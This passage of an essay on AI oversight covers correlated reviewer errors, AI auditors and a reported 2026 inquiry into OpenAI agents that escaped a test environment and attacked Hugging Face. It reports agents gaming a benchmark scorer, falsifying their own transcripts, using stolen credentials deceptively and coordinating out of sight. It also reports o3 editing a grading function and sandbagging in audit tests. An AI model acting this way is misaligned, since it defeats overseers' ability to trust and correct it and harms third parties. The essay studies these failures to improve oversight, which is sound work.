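The rows measure different kinds of error, so their levels are not comparable. The largest gap is between a second copy of the same model and any other model. In that study, models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than models from different families. If this holds for code review, the shop would gain most by avoiding an identical copy, and rather less by requiring a model from a rival vendor. Some pairs are less alike than these averages suggest. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.12 between the deviations of a Claude and a Gemini model over 62 tasks.

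A lower correlation does not guarantee fewer missed faults. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests, pairs from the same family jointly accepted 9.8% of the false claims, and pairs from different families jointly accepted 8.9%. With another type of classifier, same-family pairs had the lower rate, at 8.4% compared with 8.9%. Rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, mostly for reasons other than family.

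The formula shows how this can happen. Suppose an author and its reviewer each miss 20% of faults, with a correlation of 0.5 between their misses. The audit team then replaces the reviewer with one from another family that misses 35%, with a correlation of 0.3. The share of faults that both author and reviewer miss rises from 12% to almost 13%, so the change slightly reduces safety despite adding diversity. The team should compare reviewers on faults the author is known to miss, since this reflects both their accuracy and their overlap with the author.

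Gorbett and colleagues also describe a check that needs no answer key. The team asks two reviewers, in separate queries, whether the fix handles partial refunds correctly and whether it handles them incorrectly. A reviewer that says yes to both must be wrong about one of them, so if both reviewers do this, the team has found a shared error. After Gorbett and colleagues corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, the check exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in models' written verdicts, depending on the dataset. It cannot expose a shared error when both reviewers give the same wrong verdict in both queries, which is the usual form of a shared blind spot about tax rounding.

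### How many reviewers a panel really contains

Adding reviewers is an obvious response to unreliable ones. Suppose *n* reviewers each miss a fault with probability *p*, and every pair of them correlates at *ρ*. The share of the panel that misses a fault then has a variance of:

[*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*] × [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

For independent reviewers the second bracket equals 1. The effective number of reviewers is the number of independent ones that would give the same variance:

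*n*(effective) = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

Nine reviewers at *ρ* = 0.5 count as 9 / 5, or 1.8, independent reviewers. A thousand would count as just under 2, because the formula approaches 1 / *ρ* as the panel grows.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how strongly errors correlate among nine judges from seven model families. The judges decided, for example, whether one sentence follows from another, and Kohli counted an answer as correct if it matched the one most of 100 people gave. On the main set of 1,000 items, the judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. On two other sets, the best member beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong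 about 9% of the time.

Some of those "errors" may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences that models consistently interpret differently from most people. A panel can also be useful when it is equivalent to far fewer independent judges than it has members. The panel in *SynthAVE* was equivalent to only 2.6, yet it outperformed every one of its members.

The effective number is also a bad target to maximise. Hossain and colleagues combined six large judges, whose effective number was 1.9, with five small open ones. The two groups shared few errors, so the effective number doubled to 3.8, but the small judges added new mistakes as well as new information. The mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the majority vote of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which had an effective number of 1.4.

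The errors of people on a panel are also correlated, though perhaps less strongly. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model had an average correlation of 0.77, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. The comparison is rough because the human figures come from other research with different questions, and a surprising event raises the correlation by making everyone wrong in the same direction. By the formula, three such models count as 1.2 independent forecasters, and three people with a correlation of 0.2 count as 2.1.

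### The common-cause floor

Safety engineers face a similar problem, because two backup pumps are little better than one if they share a power supply. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* adapts the engineers' standard model of this problem to AI auditors and uses it to support one part of a three-part grade of independence, which a later section explains.

Suppose that shared components cause every reviewer built from them to miss a share *c* of all faults. Each reviewer misses each remaining fault independently, with probability *q*. The probability that all of *k* reviewers miss a fault is then:

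*c* + (1 − *c*) × *q*ᵏ

If *c* is 30% and *q* is 20%, one reviewer misses 44% of faults, two together miss 33%, and three together miss 31%. Adding reviewers on this model shrinks *q*ᵏ towards zero but leaves *c* unchanged, so 30% of faults would still get through even if the shop added a hundred.

Same-model review is even less effective if the agent that wrote the work also runs on that model. Out of every 100 faults, that agent misses 44, and every copy of the model misses 30 of those 44. So same-model reviewers, however many there are, will miss about 68% of the faults the agent leaves behind. Engineers call this share the beta factor.

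More than one shared component can contribute to the floor. If a shared model causes 20% of faults to escape and a shared logging tool independently causes 12.5%, the floor is again 30% (1 − 0.8 × 0.875). Changing the model would leave a floor of 12.5%, because both reviewers would still read the same incomplete logs.

Adding one reviewer with a different ancestry can lower the floor on missed faults, even when adding a hundred copies of the same model cannot. If the new reviewer shares no components with the others and misses a quarter of faults at random, the floor falls from 30% to 7.5%. Assuming random misses is optimistic, because different models can still fail on the same hard cases. *Who Audits Whom* cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program, written independently to one specification, failed together far more often than chance would predict. Later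 theory attributed this to some inputs being hard for all programmers, even when they work independently. Changing vendors would not remove a floor caused by such shared difficulty.

The correlation between two reviewers does not show where the floor is, or whether there is one, and neither does any other test on pairs of reviewers. A second shop could have no invisible faults. Suppose 39% of its faults are hard and 61% are easy, and each reviewer independently misses 90% of the hard ones and 15% of the easy ones. One reviewer misses 44% of faults and two both miss 33%, the same as in the first shop to the nearest percentage point. But with ten reviewers, the second shop misses about 14% of faults, while the first still misses 30%.

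Chen proves that pairwise correlations cannot determine how often a whole group fails, and measures the group failure rate directly. All 67 models tested, from 21 providers, failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted about 2%. With only 17 problems, a few wrong answer keys would change the result, and the statistical uncertainty runs from 3% to 8%. Kohli's nine judges were all wrong on 5.1% of items, while independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one in 1,000.

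*Who Audits Whom* estimates that if each judge on a panel like Kohli's misses 10% of faults, up to 46% of those misses could be common to all nine judges, even though they come from seven model families. Under an industrial safety standard, the expected share is 0.5% to 5% for electronic systems built to differ from each other. The 46% is an upper limit, since a second-shop pattern would fit the same correlation, and Kohli's judges were not auditing anything. For the most important checks, the paper recommends adding an ordinary program with fixed rules. For example, a short script can compare the tax charged with the tax refunded, to the cent, without relying on training data. It checks only those amounts, and it can still be wrong if the programmer misunderstood the rounding rule.

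### What AI auditors catch

*How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) tested auditors on a task closer to real oversight. It used logs from METR in which models had attempted difficult technical tasks and human reviewers had labelled the misbehaviour. The auditors included GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 refused the task, so Hall and Thompson could not test them.

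When Hall and Thompson allowed the auditors to flag 5% of innocent logs, the best auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking, or cheating on a task's scoring, and around 80% of the sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do. In one log, OpenAI's o3 found that it shared a software library with the program grading it, and edited the scoring function so that every submission passed. It described the plan in its reasoning, and every auditor caught the hack. The sandbagging was mostly artificial, because the models were instructed to underperform and those instructions were then removed from their written reasoning.

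When misbehaviour is rare, a 5% false-alarm rate can make most flags false. Suppose a company audits 10,000 logs, of which 100 contain sandbagging. If the auditor flags 80 of those and 495 of the other 9,900, only about one flag in seven is correct. Hall and Thompson found that catching more of the bad cases brought more false alarms. They conclude that the auditors they tested were not good enough when a company must catch almost every case, but were extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is.

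The estimate is less reliable than that suggests when misbehaviour is rare. In the example, the auditor flags 575 logs, and someone who knows its error rates can calculate the true misbehaviour rate of 1%. If the false-alarm rate were really 5.5% instead of 5%, the same 575 flags would imply a rate of about 0.3%. A company would need human reviewers to check a fairly large sample of logs without misbehaviour before it could trust such an estimate.

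Auditors also do worse when they have to find out for themselves what went wrong. In a benchmark described in *how good are slop vestigators*, AI investigators write up the findings from an audit of a message board and are scored mainly on how many of the known findings they cover. The best, Claude Opus 5, averaged 51.5%, and it handed over to the older Opus 4.8 partway through most of its runs. METR also had doubts about its own AI analysts, as the next section describes.

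Hall and Thompson have begun to study whether a model can faithfully audit another model from the same company, but they leave the question open. The o3 case shows that an OpenAI auditor will report an OpenAI model when the cheating is blatant. Subtler cases are harder to test fairly because some auditors are stricter than others, whichever model they audit. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had 16 models score the severity of failures in 2,904 coding sessions and found consistent differences, with Gemini 2.5 Flash among the harsher and Claude models among the milder. If a Gemini auditor flagged more of Claude's faults than a Claude auditor did, Gemini's general harshness might fully explain the difference.

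In a fair test, researchers would give logs from two companies' models to auditors from both companies, and set each auditor's threshold so that all of them raise the same share of false alarms. If each company's auditor then did relatively worse on its own company's logs, differences in strictness could not explain the gap. The result would not show whether the auditor was lenient or missed the same faults the model did, but the remedy would be much the same in either case, which is to add an auditor from another company.

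## The 2026 investigation of OpenAI's agents, traced from auditor to audited

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their test environment, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Their main aim was to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it.

OpenAI asked outsiders to analyse the agents' behaviour, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, joined them as a METR contractor. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes their findings and the terms they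 worked under.

The three of them could not read all the evidence, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The inquiry therefore had this appointment lineage:

OpenAI → three investigators → GPT-5.6 Sol → Sol's sub-agents

The sub-agents at the end of this chain reviewed the conduct of other OpenAI agents, some of which also ran on Sol. The table shows who controlled each part of the inquiry.

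| Part of the inquiry | What OpenAI controlled | What the investigators controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | The invitation and access to its premises | Whether to accept, and who took part |
| Dates | The first and last day in scope | Nothing |
| Questions | One of the seven, and agreement to the rest | Six, close to a list METR had published |
| Evidence | Collecting and supplying it | Requests for more, and tests for gaps |
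| Computing | About $400,000 of credits, and limits on speed | How to use them |
| Reading | Training the model that did it | The model's instructions |
| Publication | Redaction of anything not yet public | The conclusions, and a description of the terms |

### The dates and questions

OpenAI set the review period as June 26 to July 13. It chose June 26 because an agent first gained administrator access to an internal server that day, and July 13 because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place then. The transcripts and Hugging Face's account support the reason for the end date, but the investigators had no mandate to check the reason for the start date.

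OpenAI has described agents using unauthorized message boards since May and breaking further into its own systems after July 13, much of which falls outside these dates. The later events also weaken the evidence about the earlier ones, because agents had gained enough access to alter their main message board by the time OpenAI copied it on July 20. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents altered it, but they had no transcripts from those days and could not rule it out.

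METR had more say over the questions. Six of the seven resemble questions METR had proposed for such inquiries shortly before the agreement. These six cover which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did, why they did it, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the benchmark had contributed to the misconduct.

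The question was sensible, because the benchmark's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs cannot be broken into in the required way, and many agents began looking for ways to cheat after receiving an impossible task. However, the agreement excluded any inquiry into how the behaviour had arisen in training, so the investigators could report that the benchmark was partly to blame but could not investigate whether OpenAI's training was too.

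The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of its own investigation, the areas where OpenAI's staff had the most to answer for. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, write that OpenAI missed several chances to spot the activity, going back to late May. The three investigators had a mandate to oversee OpenAI's agents but not the company itself.

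### The evidence OpenAI supplied

The investigators had no direct access to OpenAI's systems. They worked from messages and transcripts that OpenAI collected for them, where each transcript records one agent's actions and written reasoning. Their view of the incident changed over three visits:

1. **July 29 to 31.** OpenAI first supplied about 80 selected transcripts and 150,000 entries from the message board. When the investigators asked for more, it added about 200 transcripts and all 1.2 million entries, but the full set of entries arrived late on the last day.
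2. **August 5 and 6.** The investigators drew 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and they could find the authors of only three. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.
3. **August 15 and 16.** OpenAI supplied about 1,200 transcripts, which it had picked with a simple search much like one the investigators had proposed. They could now trace 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that produced them, and another six to a likely author.

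Only on the last visit did the investigators learn that agents had falsified entries in their own transcripts, in at least 96 of them, or about 7% of the total. The falsified entries were small and obvious tests aimed at the automatic scorer, but a report based on the first two visits would have relied on the transcripts without mentioning that agents had tampered with some of them.

OpenAI did not supply the wider data at first. On August 3 the investigators offered it a choice between providing much more data and publishing sooner with the gaps clearly described. OpenAI chose to publish sooner because the data would take a long time to assemble. It changed course after the investigators wrote in the next draft that the transcripts probably covered only a minority of the activity. We can't know why, but the right to publish the gaps was plausibly the investigators' best bargaining tool.

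About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had deactivated after the incident. OpenAI said that its own researchers could not use it either. Deactivating the model may have been a sensible precaution, but it prevented the investigators from running it under other conditions to see what had set off its behaviour.

### The credits and the model they paid for

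METR took no payment, unlike the auditors in Gujarat, whose fees came from the plants they audited. The credits covered only the cost of running OpenAI's models, so they were more like a reviewer's token budget than a fee.

A token budget can still shape a review. OpenAI first let the investigators process 40 million tokens a minute, then raised the limit at their request to 180 million and later to 400 million. The investigators eventually had Sol read all 1,300 transcripts twelve times. If the transcripts averaged a million tokens each, which is probably too low, that would take about six and a half hours at the first limit and 39 minutes at the last. On a two-day visit, the first limit would have ruled out many second attempts.

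The credits also encouraged the investigators to use OpenAI's models. Wijk and colleagues do not say whether they could have used another company's. OpenAI might well have refused to send its confidential transcripts to a competitor, but an open-weight model running on OpenAI's own machines would have avoided that problem.

The investigators could not realistically have relied on people alone. *Humans can’t fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) compares the volume of the transcripts to 10,000 novels. At eight hours a novel, three people working 2,000 hours a year would need about 13 years to read them. According to *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* (Perrigo, 2026), the investigators warned that their reliance on AI could weaken the inquiry.

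### How the analysis agents worked

Wijk and colleagues call the copies of Sol that did the reading "analysis agents". A typical search went like this:

1. Sol read every transcript in sections, looking for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving humans. It listed the most relevant entries, explained them and rated each from 1 to 5 for importance.
2. An analysis agent studied the highest-rated entries and a random sample of the others. It could send sub-agents back to the transcripts with questions. It then wrote up its conclusions and the best examples.
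3. The investigators read some of these write-ups and checked selected passages against the transcripts.

The investigators also read many messages and some randomly chosen passages themselves. But Sol selected and described most of the evidence before they saw it.

The analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages, many of which were hard to follow, and often failed to highlight the most important findings. The investigators did not have time to read much of the analysis for three of the twelve searches of the full set of transcripts, including the search for agents evading security checks.

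If the investigators had spot-checked 60 random summaries against the transcripts and found none misleading, they could have been 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of all the summaries were misleading. That would be good enough for estimating how common a behaviour was. But with this much material, the check would be unlikely to catch a single false summary of the transcript that mattered most.

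### What went wrong

Some of the analysis agents' mistakes were ordinary. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The investigators did not notice the missing data for some time, and they expect that other errors remain in the report.

More worryingly, Sol often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to private code at Hugging Face, with a description that made the change look harmless. The analysis agent that wrote up the episode did not make clear that the agent's actions were malicious and deceptive.

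The investigators then had a second analysis agent review the same behaviour. It suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because the agent had approval from "the board" and, as far as it knew, might have had the code owner's approval too. The board was a message board, so the approval came from other agents in the same group. Albergotti compares this to giving a bank robber the benefit of the doubt because the other robbers approved the job. In terms of appointment lineage, the second reviewer accepted an authorization without checking its origin, and the authority behind it came only from the agents under investigation.

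The second review made the account worse, though a single example can't establish how often this happened. Hossain and colleagues found that strong models tend to make the same errors, which is one reason not to expect much from a second copy of the same model.

The investigators did not notice any specific case of Sol lying in its analysis. When the two analysis agents examined the malicious change, the investigators saw no outright lies and had no specific evidence that either agent had deliberately played down the deception. But the investigators had no protection against deceptive analysis and were not confident that they would have detected it. Sol had worked with other agents on activity it knew to be unwanted, and the investigators worried that reading about such cooperation might encourage more of it. Cotra told Axios in *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* that the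 team does not believe Sol deceived them but cannot confirm this.

These weaknesses affect some findings more than others. The count of about 70,000 messages and files depends little on Sol's judgement. The investigators also checked their reconstructed times for 20 actions against OpenAI's exact records, and most were accurate to within a few minutes. But the finding that agents only rarely reasoned about hiding from humans depends heavily on whether Sol recognised such reasoning and reported it fairly. OpenAI's researchers had the same impression, and OpenAI had so far found nothing notable in its own searches for severe deception. This gives the finding some support, though it comes from the company that trained the agents.

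Sol's leniency could have caused the report to miss cases of deception. Wijk and colleagues worry that Sol also exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were, so the report may overstate their abilities.

### The dispute over the word "independent"

Critics objected that nobody in another industry would call such an inquiry independent. They pointed out that OpenAI set its scope, supplied its resources, could redact the report and could decline to invite the investigators again. Jackson and Ford called the investigation's limits "terrifying". Several critics praised the investigators and blamed OpenAI for the terms.

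OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public, except the investigators' description of the general scope and terms. It sent back four rounds of comments or redactions between August 2 and August 24. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, down from over a hundred in the private report, and removed some details of how the research model was trained and used. The investigators also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. Readers cannot compare the drafts to see how much these changes mattered.

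METR also depends on companies' goodwill for future work. Wijk and colleagues state that they considered METR's working relationships and the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators after serious incidents, and that this affected some of their decisions during drafting and redaction. Their position resembles that of a company director who hopes for re-election, though few directors would disclose such an influence in writing. Further access was a real prospect, since METR is among the groups named in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November.

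The investigators can fairly reply that OpenAI paid METR nothing, invited the team back twice and gave it wider data on request. They also stand by their substantive conclusions. At the front of the report, they state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to those conclusions, except where the text notes it. This is a useful safeguard because a company that cut something important would have to let the investigators acknowledge the cut or lose the statement. In a short summary with the same title as the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) calls OpenAI's cooperation an "excellent precedent".

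The report's content also counts in its favour. Zvi Mowshowitz was disappointed by OpenAI's own report on the incident but found METR's far more revealing. His post *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026) criticises OpenAI's report for its lack of reflection on the company's decisions, safety culture and approach to alignment. METR's terms largely excluded the same subjects, so neither report fills that gap.

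The critics and the investigators are mostly arguing about different things. The critics are right that the inquiry lacked formal independence, since OpenAI was involved in almost every part of it. The investigators defend their conduct, and the evidence for that is fairly good. They published unflattering findings about OpenAI's agents and were frank about the weaknesses of their own methods. But OpenAI allowed those findings to be published, and the terms of the inquiry meant it never had to decide how to handle a damaging finding about its own management. The report is therefore much better evidence that METR could be candid about the agents than that it could have been candid about OpenAI.

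### Why one case cannot isolate the cause

Sol's lenient summaries have at least three possible explanations. The first is that Sol was simply unreliable. Its other mistakes, such as the missing data, favoured nobody, and METR had found earlier that AI agents had much worse judgement than human experts. A transcript also presents events from one agent's point of view, so a careless summary may repeat that point of view whichever model writes it.

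Another possibility is that Sol shared a blind spot with the agents it reviewed. One researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. If Sol's training included something similar, it might also have learned to treat a request or approval from another agent as legitimate. That would explain the second review, but nobody has tested it. Self-attribution bias seems less likely, because Sol was not judging its work in the conversation that had produced it. Sol accounted for only about 5% of the agents in the attack, and OpenAI's redactions make it hard for outsiders to judge how closely Sol is related to the research model behind the rest.

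OpenAI's control over the inquiry could also have contributed, though probably not through Sol's instructions, which the investigators wrote and revised with somewhat better results. The terms of access had less direct effects. The short visit and huge volume of data made the investigators depend on AI, the credits made OpenAI's models the obvious choice, and the lack of time made Sol's errors harder to catch. With more time and staff, the investigators might have corrected the same lenient summaries before relying on them.

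These explanations are compatible, and all three conditions were present throughout the inquiry. No second team worked under different terms, and no one published a comparison with another model reading the same transcripts. So even a clear case of leniency can't show how much each condition contributed.

If Sol and another company's model each audited both companies' agents, the results would help show whether shared ancestry mattered. Testing the effect of appointment would be harder, requiring two comparable teams with the same evidence, model and amount of time. One would work under OpenAI's terms, while the other would set its own questions and publish without OpenAI's approval. Researchers could then compare what each team left out.

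## How to trace and grade an overseer's lineage

The investigators of OpenAI's agents published the terms they worked under, so readers could reconstruct the inquiry's appointment lineage by hand. Most agent organizations publish no such terms, and a reviewer may exist for only a few minutes, so tracing its lineage depends on the records that the surrounding software kept.

### Records that lead back to a person

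A delegation record is a signed entry stating which party gave which agent authority to do what. The signer uses a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check who signed the entry and whether it has changed since. Dalugoda (2026), in *HDP*, describes a way to link such entries into a chain that starts with a person. For the refund fix, it would work roughly like this:

1. The developer authorizes the job. The first entry identifies the developer, states the purpose in ordinary language and sets limits, such as which tools the agents may use. By default it expires after 24 hours.
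2. The orchestrator receives the chain, checks it and adds an entry with its own identity, the time and a summary of what it intends to do.
3. The reviewer does the same, and its entry points to the orchestrator's entry as its parent.

Each new signature covers all the entries before it, so changing an old entry invalidates every signature from that point on. An auditor can follow the parent links from the reviewer back to the developer without contacting any outside service.

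In HDP's first version, however, every entry is signed with the chain issuer's key. A valid signature therefore shows that the issuer's system recorded the reviewer's entry, but not that the orchestrator or the reviewer agreed to it. Dalugoda plans to give agents their own keys, and excludes stolen keys from the analysis.

### Why both sides should sign

Separate keys allow a false claim about who appointed an agent if only the newly created agent's side (the child) signs the link to its parent, as *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Liu and Yu, 2026) shows.

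Suppose an outside firm hosts code reviewers for the online shop, and a thief steals the firm's key. The thief sets up a reviewer and names the shop's audit team as its parent. The new entry must include a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the audit team's entry, but anyone who has seen that entry can compute the hash. The thief signs the new entry with the stolen key and every check succeeds, although the audit team has never heard of the reviewer. A dishonest firm could do the same with its own key.

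In Liu and Yu's preferred design, parent and child both sign a statement containing the hash of the parent's entry and the details of the child's. The thief has no signature from the audit team, so the verifier rejects the link. Liu and Yu prove that someone who holds only the child's key could get such a link accepted only by breaking the underlying cryptography.

Liu and Yu also tested the design in a working system, where a parent passed 30 tasks to a child agent that called a tool and wrote its answer with a language model. All 30 co-signed records passed verification. When they made a false parent claim using only the child's key, the single-signature design accepted it, but the co-signed design rejected it. The average task took 813 milliseconds with co-signing and 771 without any records. In a separate test on three cloud servers, all 1,000 valid chains passed, and the system rejected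 a revoked key and an unregistered parent.

The host also signs a hash of everything its agent releases. This could be just as useful for oversight, because an orchestrator that received a signed rejection could not later present it as an approval, though it could still omit the rejection.

Co-signing fails if both signers agree to lie, and it protects only links between different hosts. If the orchestrator, the reviewer and the audit team all run under one key, whoever controls that key can sign for all of them. To prevent this, the shop would have to give the audit team its own key that the orchestrator's host cannot use. The parent must also be online to sign, and if it refuses or does not respond, the delegation fails. When the delegation is to a reviewer, this failure is safe only if work also stops until it can be reviewed.

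Few organizations have anything like this in place. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, April 2026) found no deployed protocol that could prove which person had authorized an agent's action at the third or fourth delegation. It called for two-way signing as a research goal.

Standards are also at an early stage. Existing audit logs do not represent delegation consistently, according to *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026), a proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. The September version, *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026), was still an individual draft, and the IETF had declined a request for a session on the subject in July, according to the history of *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction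 Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026). Work on proving an agent's identity is further along. An IETF working group has adopted *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, a set of proposed best practices.

### What the records leave out

Even a perfect chain of signatures would omit much of an overseer's lineage. HDP has fields for the person who authorized the work, its purpose and limits, and each agent that took part, but none for who nominated a reviewer, wrote its brief, funds it or can dismiss it. Liu and Yu's records have optional fields that could hold such facts, but no one is required to fill them in.

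Some designs record how authority can end. In *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), a human owner issues an agent's credential with an expiry date, and the system allows early revocation. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the company ChainIT about its own product, lists who granted the authority, whether the agent may pass it on and what would revoke it. But an orchestrator can get rid of a reviewer without revoking anything, by leaving the credential valid and never calling the reviewer again.

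Leaving out the brief's author matters because the brief can undo a good appointment. *AION* (2026), a system for analysing data over time, has rules to stop its agents from merely carrying out the orchestrator's first wording, which would gradually weaken the review chain's independence. Its analysis agents may ask whether the orchestrator posed the wrong question, and lower-ranking agents cannot dismiss a reviewer's objections. This design argument is untested, but it fits the earlier refund example, in which a reviewer followed a narrow brief exactly and approved a faulty fix.

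It also matters who decides what happens to a verdict. *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (2026) compares rules that let a reviewer only advise on another agent's decisions, reject them on specified grounds, or replace any of them. The same recommendation can lead to different outcomes under different rules. Requiring evidence before a reviewer can overrule protects decisions that were already correct. Broad powers can do better, though, when acceptable but mediocre decisions are common and the reviewer can improve them.

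Auditors will therefore need other sources. The edit history of a prompt file can show who wrote the brief, and billing records can show whose budget paid for the review. Logs of reviewers starting and stopping can reveal rejections that someone discarded.

These sources can also show who influenced a reviewer without having authority over it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) recommends two separate graphs, one showing who passed authority to whom and the other showing where information came from. A coding agent whose comments the reviewer reads would appear in the second graph but perhaps not in the first.

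### Testing each power separately

The closest published methods concern permissions rather than independence. In *VERA* (2026), an agent stays active after someone withdraws a grant as long as an unbroken chain still connects it to the root. The method does not cover posts that need several parties' approval. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) records, for each running agent, the smallest sets of root grants that would each be enough to justify its authority.

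The same standard graph methods can test whether an overseer depends on the agents it reviews. The procedure below is a new use of these methods, and nobody has tried it on a working agent organization.

1. List the overseers, the reviewed agents and the date of the review.
2. For each overseer, find out who nominated it, chose it, wrote its brief, set its budget, supplied its information, could dismiss it and could override its verdict. Draw a separate, dated link for each power.
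3. Note whether parties hold a power jointly, so that all must agree, or as alternatives, so that any one of them can act.
4. If another agent holds a power, trace that agent in the same way, until every chain reaches its root of authority.
5. Apply the necessity test. Delete the reviewed agents from the graph and ask whether the overseer could still have held its post. If not, it depends on them.
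6. Apply the sufficiency test. Keep only the reviewed agents and anyone they could install by themselves, and ask whether they could have installed the overseer alone. If so, it depends on them.
7. Treat any link that nobody can establish as dependent.

An overseer is independent with respect to a power if it passes both tests for that power, and independent overall only if it passes them for every power. If a dependent agent chose or briefed the overseer, the overseer is dependent too.

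In symbols, let *A* be the set of reviewed agents, *r* the root of authority and *v* the overseer. Let Reach(*S*) be everyone whom the parties in *S* could install without outside help, including through agents they had installed first. Then:

*A* is necessary if *v* is not in Reach({*r*}) after deleting *A* from the graph.

*A* is sufficient if *v* is in Reach(*A*).

The two tests give the same answer in a simple chain, where each agent has one appointer, but they can differ when two parties share a power. The table shows four ways an orchestrator under review and an independent registry could divide the choice of a reviewer.

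| Who chooses the reviewer | Is the orchestrator necessary? | Is it sufficient? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The registry | No | No | Independent |
| The orchestrator nominates and the registry confirms | Yes | No | Dependent |
| Either can choose alone | No | Yes | Dependent |
| The orchestrator | Yes | Yes | Dependent |

The second row is nomination capture, which a search for the final decision-maker would miss. The third row is strict, since the registry may have made the choice. But an orchestrator that could have chosen for itself may have let the registry choose only because the registry's candidate suited it.

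For dismissal, the tests are whether the orchestrator's consent is sufficient or necessary to remove a reviewer. If it is sufficient, the orchestrator can remove a strict reviewer on its own. If it is necessary, the orchestrator can block the removal of a lenient one. Checking only for sufficiency would leave a captured reviewer in place.

Dates matter because the power to choose or dismiss a reviewer can change hands. Suppose the orchestrator picks a reviewer on Monday and the board gives that power to the registry on Tuesday. A graph of Wednesday's powers would show the registry as the chooser, although the orchestrator picked the reviewer who still holds the post. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* makes a related point about permissions, that current links alone can mislead when the right answer depends on history. The relevant time for membership is when someone chose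 the reviewer, and for dismissal it is the period of the review, when a threat could affect the verdict.

Permissions also go out of date while work continues. Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that a delegated agent can keep running after its parent has changed the plan. A long review may therefore need a new trace partway through.

### A worked example with three reviewers

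Suppose the shop's human board (H) appoints an orchestrator (O) and a registry (R), a separate program that keeps a list of approved reviewers. O creates a review lead (L). L picks and briefs two reviewers, V1 and V2, and can dismiss them. R picks a third reviewer, V3, at random, but O writes V3's brief and can dismiss V3. The three reviewers examine O's work.

Choosing: H → O → L → V1 and V2; H → R → V3

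Briefing and dismissing: H → O → L → V1 and V2; H → O → V3

Of the three reviewers, only V3 is independent in membership. Without O, the board can still appoint R, and R can still pick V3. But nobody can create L, which picks V1 and V2, so O is necessary for both. O is also sufficient for both, because it can create L on its own. It cannot pick V3 without R.

O could write V3's brief alone, and deleting O would leave nobody to instruct V3. O could also dismiss V3 alone, and deleting O would leave nobody able to do so. No reviewer is independent in all three powers.

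| Reviewer | Chosen by | Briefed by | Can be dismissed by | Independent in membership | Independent in all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | L | L | L | No | No |
| V2 | L | L | L | No | No |
| V3 | R | O | O | Yes | No |
| V3 after the change below | R | R | R | Yes | Yes |

The board could give R the power to brief and dismiss V3. R would have to write a new brief, because O's instructions would stay in force if R only gained the right to change them. V3 would then be independent in all three powers, but it would still be only one of three reviewers. If a majority vote decides, V1 and V2 can approve O's work over V3's objection.

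Counting co-option by start date, as is done for company boards, would put V3 in the same group as the two reviewers that O's own review lead picked, because all three started after O.

V3's independence is also fragile. If O filled the list from which R draws, V3's membership depends on O, and the lottery only chooses among O's candidates. If O can ask for another draw whenever it dislikes the result, it can in effect dismiss V3. If O can dismiss R, it has power over everyone R picks. If nobody knows who sets V3's token budget, the shop should assume that O does until someone finds out.

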